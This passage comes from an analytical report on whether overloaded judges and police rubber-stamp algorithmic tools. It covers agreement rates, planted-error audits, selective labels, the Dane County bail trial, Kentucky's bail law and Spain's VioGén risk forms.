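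The hotel study also tested something like a higher *L*. In another condition, participants lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. Haduong and Smith had expected this to make them use the advice better, but participants became somewhat worse at rejecting wrong advice, by 6% without an explanation and 8% with one from the chatbot. The checking model predicts more care when the penalty for mistakes is larger, but this assumes that people can find the mistakes. People are barely better than chance at recognising fake hotel reviews. If *d* is close to zero, a penalty for missing errors makes people more anxious without helping them find more errors.

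A timer is still a poor substitute for a queue of cases. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) came closer with a laboratory experiment on service work, in which a heavier load meant that customers arrived faster. Both a heavier load and a better algorithm made participants more willing to use the algorithm's advice. But *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan account of the study, reports that the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the recommendations to make fast decisions, so they could accept the advice and still take their time.

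*Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, a 2022 working paper by the same researchers, reported that the effect of load grew over time. Busier participants served more customers, so they got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback on its results. That is a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, but it probably applies less to courts, where a judge may wait months to learn how a decision turned out, or never find out.

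None of these experiments on time pressure or load used judges or police officers. The pathologists were professionals doing a task from their own work, and they showed the smallest clear effect. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, so results from lay people may overstate the effect on an experienced judge. They may also understate it, because an afternoon on the alien medicine task is much less tiring than a year of backlog.

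### Following the advice one already agrees with

Officials may also accept a tool's answer because it matches what they already thought. *'Just Like I Thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition more than those that contradicted it. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The officers did not defer to the system blindly, though the experiment did not vary their workload.

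Selective adherence is the related idea that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested it in the Netherlands. Participants followed advice more when it fitted a group stereotype, but it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suspected that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm led them to treat families claiming childcare benefits unfairly. Across all the experiments, people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice.

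These findings seriously challenge the idea that machines have a special authority over officials, but they are less of a challenge to the idea that workload matters. An officer with plenty of time might look for evidence against a first impression, while a busy officer who sees the tool confirm it has a convenient reason to stop. Neither study tested the combination of a heavy workload and a tool that confirms the officer's first impression. If busy officers do stop there, the officer and the tool could make the same mistake, and the officer would treat their agreement as confirmation.

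### When overload makes people ignore the tool

Reading and assessing advice is work, so a busy person can save time by ignoring it. Research on medical software has found that doctors who receive too many recommendations develop alert fatigue and accept far fewer of them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews this research, along with evidence that people accept AI advice less often when it takes more effort to process. For people who consider themselves experts, part of that effort is repeatedly deciding whether to trust the tool.

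Time pressure has also made people more likely to accept a tool's output in experiments. But Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. This makes sense because keeping the answer they already had was quickest. When the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, accepting it is quickest.

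Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled another reason to ignore a tool, which is that a judge has a limited capacity to respond to "high risk" predictions. When the tool disagrees with what the judge would otherwise have done, the chance that the judge follows it starts at a baseline and falls as the share of cases flagged as high-risk rises. For example, if the baseline is 80% and the chance falls by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of flagged cases, the judge would follow the tool in 70% of these disagreements when a fifth of cases are flagged, and in 50% when three-fifths are. In another version of the model, the judge stops responding to the tool once the share of flagged cases passes a limit.

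Raji and Liu ran simulations with data from a Wisconsin court. When they lowered the score that counted as high risk, the tool flagged more people and had less effect on the simulated judges. This result follows from their assumptions about the judges, so it is not evidence that real judges behave this way. They acknowledged that the evidence from places with scarce resources is mixed, and that people there may instead over-rely on a tool.

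The same backlog could make officials accept more drafts and dismiss more warnings, because agreeing with a warning can create more work. A judge can close a file by signing a draft ruling, but agreeing with a high-risk flag may require an investigator, a hearing or a place in jail. The Allegheny hotline investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. Its staff could change which families they investigated, but they could not act on every additional warning.

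## What does a high rate of agreement with a tool prove?

The simplest reason to accept a tool's answer is that it is right. Spanish police reportedly keep VioGén's risk score about 95% of the time. They could reach that rate by signing whatever appears on the screen, or by examining every case and finding the score wrong in one out of twenty.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a tool proposes a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Reviewer A studies the files and overrides exactly those 50. Reviewer B overrides 50 cases at random and, because 5% of the proposals are wrong, catches two or three errors on average. Both agree with the tool 95% of the time. The table also includes Reviewer C, who approves every proposal, and shows B's average result.

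| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of wrong outputs overridden | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 100% | 5% | No overrides |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 95 | 50 |

B ends up with almost twice as many errors as C, because B leaves 47 or 48 errors in place and turns about as many correct outputs into new errors. An auditor who treated overrides as proof of independent thought would still rank B above C.

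A high agreement rate can prove that errors got through if the tool's accuracy is known. If a tool gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, a reviewer who agrees with it 99% of the time has overridden only ten outputs, so at least 40 errors must have got through. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer looked for them.

### Agreeing and giving way

People can also agree with a tool without being influenced by it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) classifies decisions by what the person would have done with and without the recommendation. An "always aligned" decision matches the tool either way, while a "yielding" decision matches it only because the person saw the recommendation. An ordinary log records both as agreement.

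A court can measure how much a tool influences its judges by running it silently for a while, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. If judges match 88% of the hidden recommendations and 95% of the displayed ones in similar cases, the display has changed about 7% of decisions. This assumes that no judge decides against the tool just because of what it recommended. The comparison matters because agreement can be high even when a tool has no influence. Utah judges, who had no recommendations, eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, so a program that always recommended approval would have matched 98% of their decisions.

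Yielding to a tool is different from rubber-stamping its output. A judge who sees an unexpected score, rereads the file and changes their mind for good reason has yielded without rubber-stamping. A judge who signs without reading is rubber-stamping, but may be always aligned if reading the file would have led to the same decision.

### Measures that tell reviewers apart

A reviewer who overrides everything catches every error, so the share of wrong outputs overridden needs a second measure, such as the share of overrides that are right. Another option is to compare how often people accept correct advice with how often they accept wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates both rates only for cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes agreement that would have happened anyway. Reviewer B accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 95% of the wrong ones,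 as we would expect from someone who cannot tell them apart.

Agreement rates should be calculated separately for each kind of output. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case study in which a recruiting manager looks properly at candidates the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A police force could likewise review high scores carefully and sign off low ones unread, and its overall agreement rate would not show this.

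The time spent on each case is easier to record, but it is mostly useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be proper checks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists lack of time among the obstacles to noticing that a system has gone wrong. Nobody can check a 55-page file in 40 seconds, but a reviewer who has a file open for fifteen minutes may not be reading it.

The most direct test is to plant known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. At many airports, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that staff at one European airport caught 88% of the images. However, screeners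 there rated 34% of the images as visibly artificial or as showing an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may catch such images because they look fake, and still miss a real weapon.

Crime laboratories have used a similar method. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center submits invented cases to its own examiners as if they were real. Secrecy matters because examiners who know they are being tested may behave differently, which can inflate their accuracy, as *Blind testing in firearms* explains. For AI systems, the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. A court that planted wrong drafts would also need a reliable way to withdraw them before they took effect.

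Planted errors can change the behaviour they are used to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters on a screen. When the researchers mixed 50 trials with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Planting false facial matches might therefore do little to help officers notice an outdated criminal record.

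The fault in the Allegheny child welfare tool tested staff much as deliberately planted errors would have. Investigators' later findings support the staff's judgement about scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency went on to provide services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

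### Errors that nobody can observe

An auditor in Los Angeles can reopen a debt file and see that the claim was too old. A bail decision is harder to audit because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

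Suppose a judge follows a tool in all of 1,000 cases, jailing 200 people and releasing 800, of whom 80 commit a crime before trial. Those 80 wrong predictions are visible if the police detect the crimes. But anywhere from 0 to 200 of the people jailed might have stayed out of trouble if released. The tool was therefore wrong in between 8% and 28% of cases, and better records of these decisions would not narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most.

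Overrides have the same problem, but only in one direction. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may find out it was a mistake, but a judge who jails someone against its advice will not. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar difficulty at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

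Even a visible outcome may not show that a risk score was wrong. If a score correctly gives a group of people a 20% chance of reoffending, one in five of them will reoffend. A judge may also depart from the score for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that in sentencing these reasons include deterrence and just punishment. The count of 50 errors therefore suits facial matches and draft rulings better than risk scores, because someone may later establish whether the match was the right person or whether the draft misstated the law.

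Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when a court assigns cases to judges at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail study by Kleinberg and others that used this method. Lenient judges released some defendants similar to those whom strict judges jailed, and the researchers used the released defendants' outcomes to estimate what the jailed ones might have done. They had to rely on assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

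### From weak research designs to strong ones

Agreement rates are the weakest evidence of a tool's influence because they include no comparison with decisions made without it. An independent audit adds information about errors but cannot show whether the tool caused them.

A before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a tool's influence than a rate of agreement. Before Allegheny County introduced its score, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Anyone who saw only the second figure could overestimate the tool's influence. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the kinds of calls at the time, so the tool is a reasonable explanation for the 13-point rise. Many other comparisons are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies of risk tools,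 more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by randomizing whether the judge sees the tool's score in each case, as in the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. This design also partly solves the selective labels problem. Commenting on a method developed by Ben-Michael and others, D'Amour explains that researchers can measure how the tool changes the number of each kind of error without knowing the total of either.

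Suppose a trial randomly assigns 500 cases to each of two groups. Without the score, judges jail 100 people, and 50 of those released reoffend. With the score, they jail 120, and 40 of those released reoffend. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so judges with the score jailed about ten more of them. The other ten or so extra people they jailed would not have reoffended. Nobody knows how many people the judges jailed unnecessarily in total, but the score added about ten. A real trial would also have to allow for chance differences between the groups.

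In trials of these tools, the same judge usually sees the score in some cases and not in others, which can distort the result. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees the score only occasionally may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently, then start following it once it appears in every file. The trial could then underestimate the effect of full adoption.

Trials can also end too soon to detect rubber-stamping, which may develop over months as reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, in which the median participant made 28 decisions. Only 68 trials took place in real settings, and only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the tool was gone. The researchers propose giving some people the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using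 it at different times. Comparing new users with experienced ones would show the effect of habit, and comparing people who had just lost the tool with people who never had it would show whether using it had changed people's own skills.

None of these designs isolates the effect of workload. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign both the tool and the workload, which requires four groups, with normal and heavy caseloads, each with and without the tool. Suppose a heavier caseload raises the share of wrong decisions from 8% to 11% without the tool, and from 5% to 10% with it. Overload then adds three percentage points without the tool and five with it, so the two additional points depend on having the tool. The tool still reduces errors under both caseloads, but by less when reviewers are busy. To find out whether busy reviewers had stopped checking, the researchers would also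 need to count how many of the tool's wrong outputs the reviewers overrode.

No court or police study of this kind appears to exist. The research on judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe consists of laboratory experiments, observational studies and the Dane County trial, which they call the first randomised field trial of its kind. The alien medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues came close to the four-group design, but used timers instead of a caseload. Courts could run such an experiment without overloading anyone by choosing at random which judges get extra help first.

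### When few overrides are reasonable

Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 23% of yes-or-no cases. The tool will be right and the reviewer wrong in 19% of all cases, and the reverse will be true in 4%. A reviewer who overrode the tool at every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 95% to 80%. It makes more sense to override only for a specific reason, such as a phone call from social services about something the tool could not have known.

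People don't always follow a tool when it is more accurate than they are. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The treatment group followed its recommendations less, apparently replacing them with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

Even a reviewer who would recognise an error may have good reason not to look for it. In a test of AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted a full check as 27 minutes of lost time and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every draft was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of them were wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer if those figures hold.

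Signing off an accurate tool's output without checking it may be efficient, but it may not satisfy a legal requirement for a human decision. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful under UK data protection law, the ICO asks whether a person could really influence the decision before it took effect, or simply applied the output without considering whether it was appropriate. A tool's high accuracy does not show whether the human involvement was meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), also notes that what is true of most of a population may not be true of a particular person. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary of the draft, says that a human must assess every decision about a person and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

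By that standard, a reviewer with the necessary authority and training is meaningfully involved if they consider all 1,000 cases properly, even if they agree with the tool every time. Reviewer B was not meaningfully involved, despite overriding the tool 50 times.

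## Do judges follow risk scores?

In an experiment with real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, court staff calculated risk scores for arrested people but gave the scores to the person deciding on bail in only about half of the cases. Decisions moved only slightly towards the tool's recommendations when the scores were available. Studies of other American courts have also found that judges often override such recommendations, although a Kentucky law that set out what judges should do when a score was low changed their decisions considerably.

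### From the jail to the hearing

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with money from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted it. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), they include all of Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey.

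The PSA is a points system based on nine factors, mainly past convictions and missed court dates, along with age and the current charge. It doesn't use race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

A separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, combines these scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation for the judge. Two counties could therefore give the same person the same scores and recommend different outcomes. In Dane County the main choice was between a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return, and cash bail, which they must deposit with the court before they can leave jail.

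A court commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings, made this choice. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that each hearing typically lasted three to seven minutes and that the commissioner saw about 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. The commissioner had usually read the charges and the police officer's sworn statement beforehand, and looked at them again along with the PSA printout when the clerk called the case. A prosecutor and a public defender could then speak, although both had often received the printout only minutes before the session began.

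If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner would ordinarily order one. In research from the 1970s that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges elsewhere also appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation when setting bail, though they said they weighed many factors. Busy judges may therefore already have a shortcut in the prosecutor's recommendation, which could be one reason why adding a risk score makes little difference.

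### What the trial found

The county randomised the printouts by case number. Staff gave the commissioner a printout if the number was even and withheld it if odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The first year produced 1,891 cases for analysis, counting only each person's first arrest in the study.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions in these cases with the tool's recommendations, including those the commissioner never saw. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

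| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds when the tool recommended one | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bonds in all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 75.5% of the time with the printout and 70% of the time without it. The commissioner therefore overrode about a quarter of the recommendations he or she saw, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives 70% as the share of recommendations that judges followed when they had the tool.

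The tool's recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions. Even when the printout recommended cash bail, the commissioner gave a signature bond in 48% of cases. There were 705 signature bonds in each group, with and without the printout, which is why Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on decisions. But the printout seems to have changed which people had to pay, with some going free who would otherwise have paid and a similar number paying who would otherwise have gone free.

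To measure whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment let them estimate how the printout changed its frequency. They found no significant change in either kind. They also estimated that following the tool automatically would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who didn't need it, so the commissioner had good reason to reject some recommendations.

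Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported on the full thirty months, with two years of follow-up. The printout had a modest but statistically significant effect in the direction of the recommendations, and the effect was larger for some groups than for others. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

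These changes had no detectable effect on criminal activity before the case ended, missed court dates or days in jail. The rate of criminal activity was 27% without the printout and 28% with it. Danser and colleagues suggested this was because the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, and because bail itself seemed to have little effect. They estimated that only about 5% of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

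If so, the unchanged crime figures are poor evidence about whether the commissioner thought independently. Someone who copied every recommendation might have produced nearly the same figures, because bail made so little difference to behaviour. The decisions themselves are better evidence against rubber-stamping, since they differed from the recommendation in a quarter of cases.

### One commissioner and his printouts

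Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the vast majority of the hearings during the trial. Nearly two thousand cases are enough to estimate how the printout affected his decisions, but they provide little evidence of how much other people would vary. A colleague who trusted the tool more, or had less experience, could have produced quite different results.

Hanson told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the scores he had not been given. He could rarely be sure, because the staff who calculated them had more information and more time to search the records. But if his guesses influenced his decisions, the tool also affected cases without a printout, and the trial would have underestimated its effect.

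He liked the PSA and called it "the best tool I have". He started with the score for missing court and the records behind it, then checked whether the person already had a case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude, and less to the overall recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a hurried debate about community standards than on evidence. He told the researchers he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or jail time.

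Hanson valued the tool partly because it searched records he did not have time to search himself, and he then made his own decision about bail. This is a sensible way to use decision support, but an error in the record search could have affected his decision even when he overrode the recommendation. He sometimes had a chance to notice such an error, because commissioners could look up a person's criminal history on a computer in the courtroom.

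The printout also affected the hearing in ways that the bail figures don't capture. Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with it. If nobody mentioned the PSA, court staff often brought it up. A prosecutor who expected to have to justify every departure from the tool's recommendation might have asked for something closer to it.

The tool had much more control over supervision. A commissioner could refer a released person to the county's Pretrial Services office and specify one of four levels of supervision, which determined requirements such as how often the person had to check in. Commissioners rarely, if ever, specified the level. If there was a printout, the office automatically used the level the printout recommended. Otherwise, its staff chose the level themselves. The cases with a printout were close to de facto automation, because the software's recommendation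 took effect when the commissioner did not use the power to decide. Greiner and colleagues reported this as a detail of procedure.

It isn't clear that workload was the reason. Commissioners may have considered the level unimportant, or thought Pretrial Services should handle it. They chose some conditions themselves, such as drug testing and electronic monitoring. Still, an auditor who looked only at bail would have seen that commissioners often overrode the tool, but would have missed that the tool was in effect setting the level.

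### The difference a recommendation makes

Hanson cared more about the scores than the recommendation, but in Kentucky the recommendation had a large effect of its own. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. At the time, Kentucky used its own checklist, which gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

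A court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could also mention the person's risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how the state calculated risk. Judges could still set money bail, but they had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

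Albright compared people at low or moderate risk, whose cases now came with a recommendation, with those at high risk, whose cases did not. Decisions to release people without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group relative to the second. The rise was around 40% among people just below the high-risk threshold.

The recommendation was only partly responsible for this, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributed a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to recognise them as low-risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

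Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

*P*(misconduct) × *B* > *P*(detention) × *D*

Here *P*(misconduct) is the chance that the person will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would then face. *P*(detention) is the chance that money bail will keep the person in jail, and *D* is the downside of that detention for the judge.

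For example, suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and *B* is 10, while the chance of detention under money bail is 50% and *D* is 3. The expected loss is 2 from releasing the person and 1.5 from setting money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lowers *B* to 6 without changing the judge's estimate of the person's risk, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the person.

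Albright also gives anecdotal support for this idea. After a person released on low bail in Milwaukee went on to kill, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. But the court records can't show why a judge followed a recommendation. Kentucky's recommendations came from the state legislature, so some judges may have been complying with a new public policy more than deferring to software. Their decisions would still have changed, but for a less worrying reason.

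Kentucky's judges also often departed from the recommendation. About 90% of cases qualified for the new recommendation of release without money bail, whereas judges had previously released only 32% of people that way. Even if that share had risen by half, judges would still have required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They made these decisions over the telephone in a few minutes, and overriding the recommendation took almost no effort.

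An earlier study by Megan Stevenson (2018) examined the effects of the same law as a whole. Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from the law's other effects. This matters for any claim about whether judges follow "the algorithm", because adding a recommendation to a score that judges already have can change their decisions.

### Do overrides make decisions better?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long used a risk tool and often overrode it. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could compare judges who had similar defendants.

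The researchers needed to separate a judge's skill from leniency. A strict judge will see less crime among the people released simply because there are fewer of them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 700 whom the tool rated safest. For any of those 700 whom the judge had jailed, they used estimates from other judges' cases.

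By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of new arrests and missed court dates by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the court's data. The two groups of judges also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

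The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are a better one. They were also more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

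Most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes by following the tool, which seems to contradict the Dane County result, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Dane County researchers used the tool's recommendations unadjusted. These called for cash bail in over a third of cases, while the commissioner ordered it in a quarter, so much of the tool's poor performance could have come from being too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed this problem by making the tool as lenient as each judge. The tools and populations also differed, so a court can't assume that either result applies to its own judges.

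### Does the influence grow with time?

Virginia provides the best evidence from a court on whether judges defer more to a tool as it becomes familiar. The state introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep more low-risk people out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study in which Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence fell over time.

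The scores' falling influence is the opposite of what we would expect if judges had begun to rubber-stamp them. But it doesn't necessarily mean that judges were reviewing the scores carefully, and Stevenson and Doleac found patterns in some departures that a court would want to investigate. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret the racial difference as a possible sign of bias among the judges.

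Researchers who observed courts and interviewed the people in them also found that judges don't use these tools as the designers intended. Albright cites work by Angèle Christin and Dasha Pruss on this gap, which researchers call "decoupling". In Dane County, for example, the printouts remained available when judges later reviewed a person's bail, but few judges consulted them. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, looked at the two main scores and the records behind them. He paid little attention to the recommendation, and little to the violence flag because he didn't know how the tool calculated it.

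The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had listed poor understanding of a system among the pressures that could make officials rely on it too much. McNamara saw poor understanding as a reason to rely on the PSA less. In the researchers' account of their interviews, neither he nor Hanson gave a heavy caseload as a reason for following the PSA.

### How much this says about overloaded courts

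Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on these tools or use them as mental shortcuts. They thought this should ease fears of automation bias, but asked for more studies that follow judges over time. Their conclusion is fair for American risk scores, because judges have departed from the tools' advice in large numbers, and in the one randomised trial the printout did not significantly increase their mistakes.

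The evidence from these courts also counts against the strongest version of the workload argument, which is that haste alone is enough to make officials follow risk scores. A commissioner may see up to 40 people in an afternoon, and a judge may set bail by telephone in a few minutes. If haste were enough, they should have followed the scores.

However, the trial measured how much the printout changed decisions, not how much attention people paid to each case. The commissioner could have skimmed the police statement whenever he had a printout, and the trial would still have found little influence if he usually reached the same decision as he would have without one.

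The trial also didn't vary the commissioner's caseload, so it can't show what would have happened if he had seen 20 or 80 people a day instead of 40. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people in other fields respond to automated advice, and suggest that research on judges account for this.

The evidence is also narrow because it comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools, most of which are closer to a scorecard than to modern machine learning. The search was not exhaustive and excluded software that drafts documents. A judge in Spain or a police officer in England may use a different tool, have a different legal duty and decide with no one else present to argue with.

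Overriding these scores was also unusually easy. Hanson could order a signature bond as readily as cash bail, and a judge in Kentucky needed only a couple of words to reject a recommendation, so agreeing would have saved either of them little time. For supervision in Dane County, however, the tool's level took effect unless the commissioner specified another, and commissioners almost never did. One example can't prove that the default was responsible, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the bail results to systems where disagreeing takes more work.

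Researchers could start to test the effect of workload by comparing busy and quiet days in Dane County. Sessions there tended to be longer and involve more people on Tuesdays and after public holidays. If a full list makes a commissioner rely more on the tool, the printout should have changed more decisions on those days. The people arrested over a long weekend may differ from those arrested midweek, but the cases without a printout would help researchers account for that.

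## Do police officers overrule scores and matches?

Spanish police reportedly keep the automatic risk score in about 95% of domestic violence cases, while the court commissioner in Dane County followed his tool's recommendation in about three-quarters of cases. The two figures are hard to compare because Spanish officers are allowed to raise a score but not lower it, and the 95% seems to come from records that end in 2013. Facial recognition is even harder to assess, because an arrest leaves a record but a match that a detective ignores may not.

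### From an interview to a score

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for tracking cases of violence against women by current or former partners. The ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When police learn of an assault, from the woman herself or another source, an officer interviews her and fills in a risk form on a computer.

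San Martín Segura's legal study of the system, *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (2023), explains that the officer marks each risk indicator on the form as present, absent or unknown. The first version had 20 indicators, and the version the study describes had 39. They include weapons, recent threats, jealousy, addiction, and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. The software gives some answers more weight than others and combines them to assign a risk level. The rules are fixed, so the same answers always produce the same level, but the ministry has not published the weights.

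The designers made this first form sensitive so that it would miss few dangerous cases, even though that means rating some women's risk too high. Officers later use a second form, meant to be more exact, to check whether the risk has changed.

The ministry's security department set out the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). The officer must complete the form before the woman leaves the police station, and should try to check her account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents. If more information arrives, the officer can redo the assessment for up to 72 hours. Each level brings its own compulsory protection, which starts immediately.

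| Risk level | Examples of the protection required | Time limit for later reassessments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days if a court measure is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home, workplace or children's school, and an escort to court if needed | 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
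| Extreme | Permanent police protection and intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

An officer who accepts a "low" rating therefore also accepts that the rules don't require anyone to patrol the woman's street. The police may add any other measure they think useful, but they have to find the staff for it.

### Where the 95% comes from

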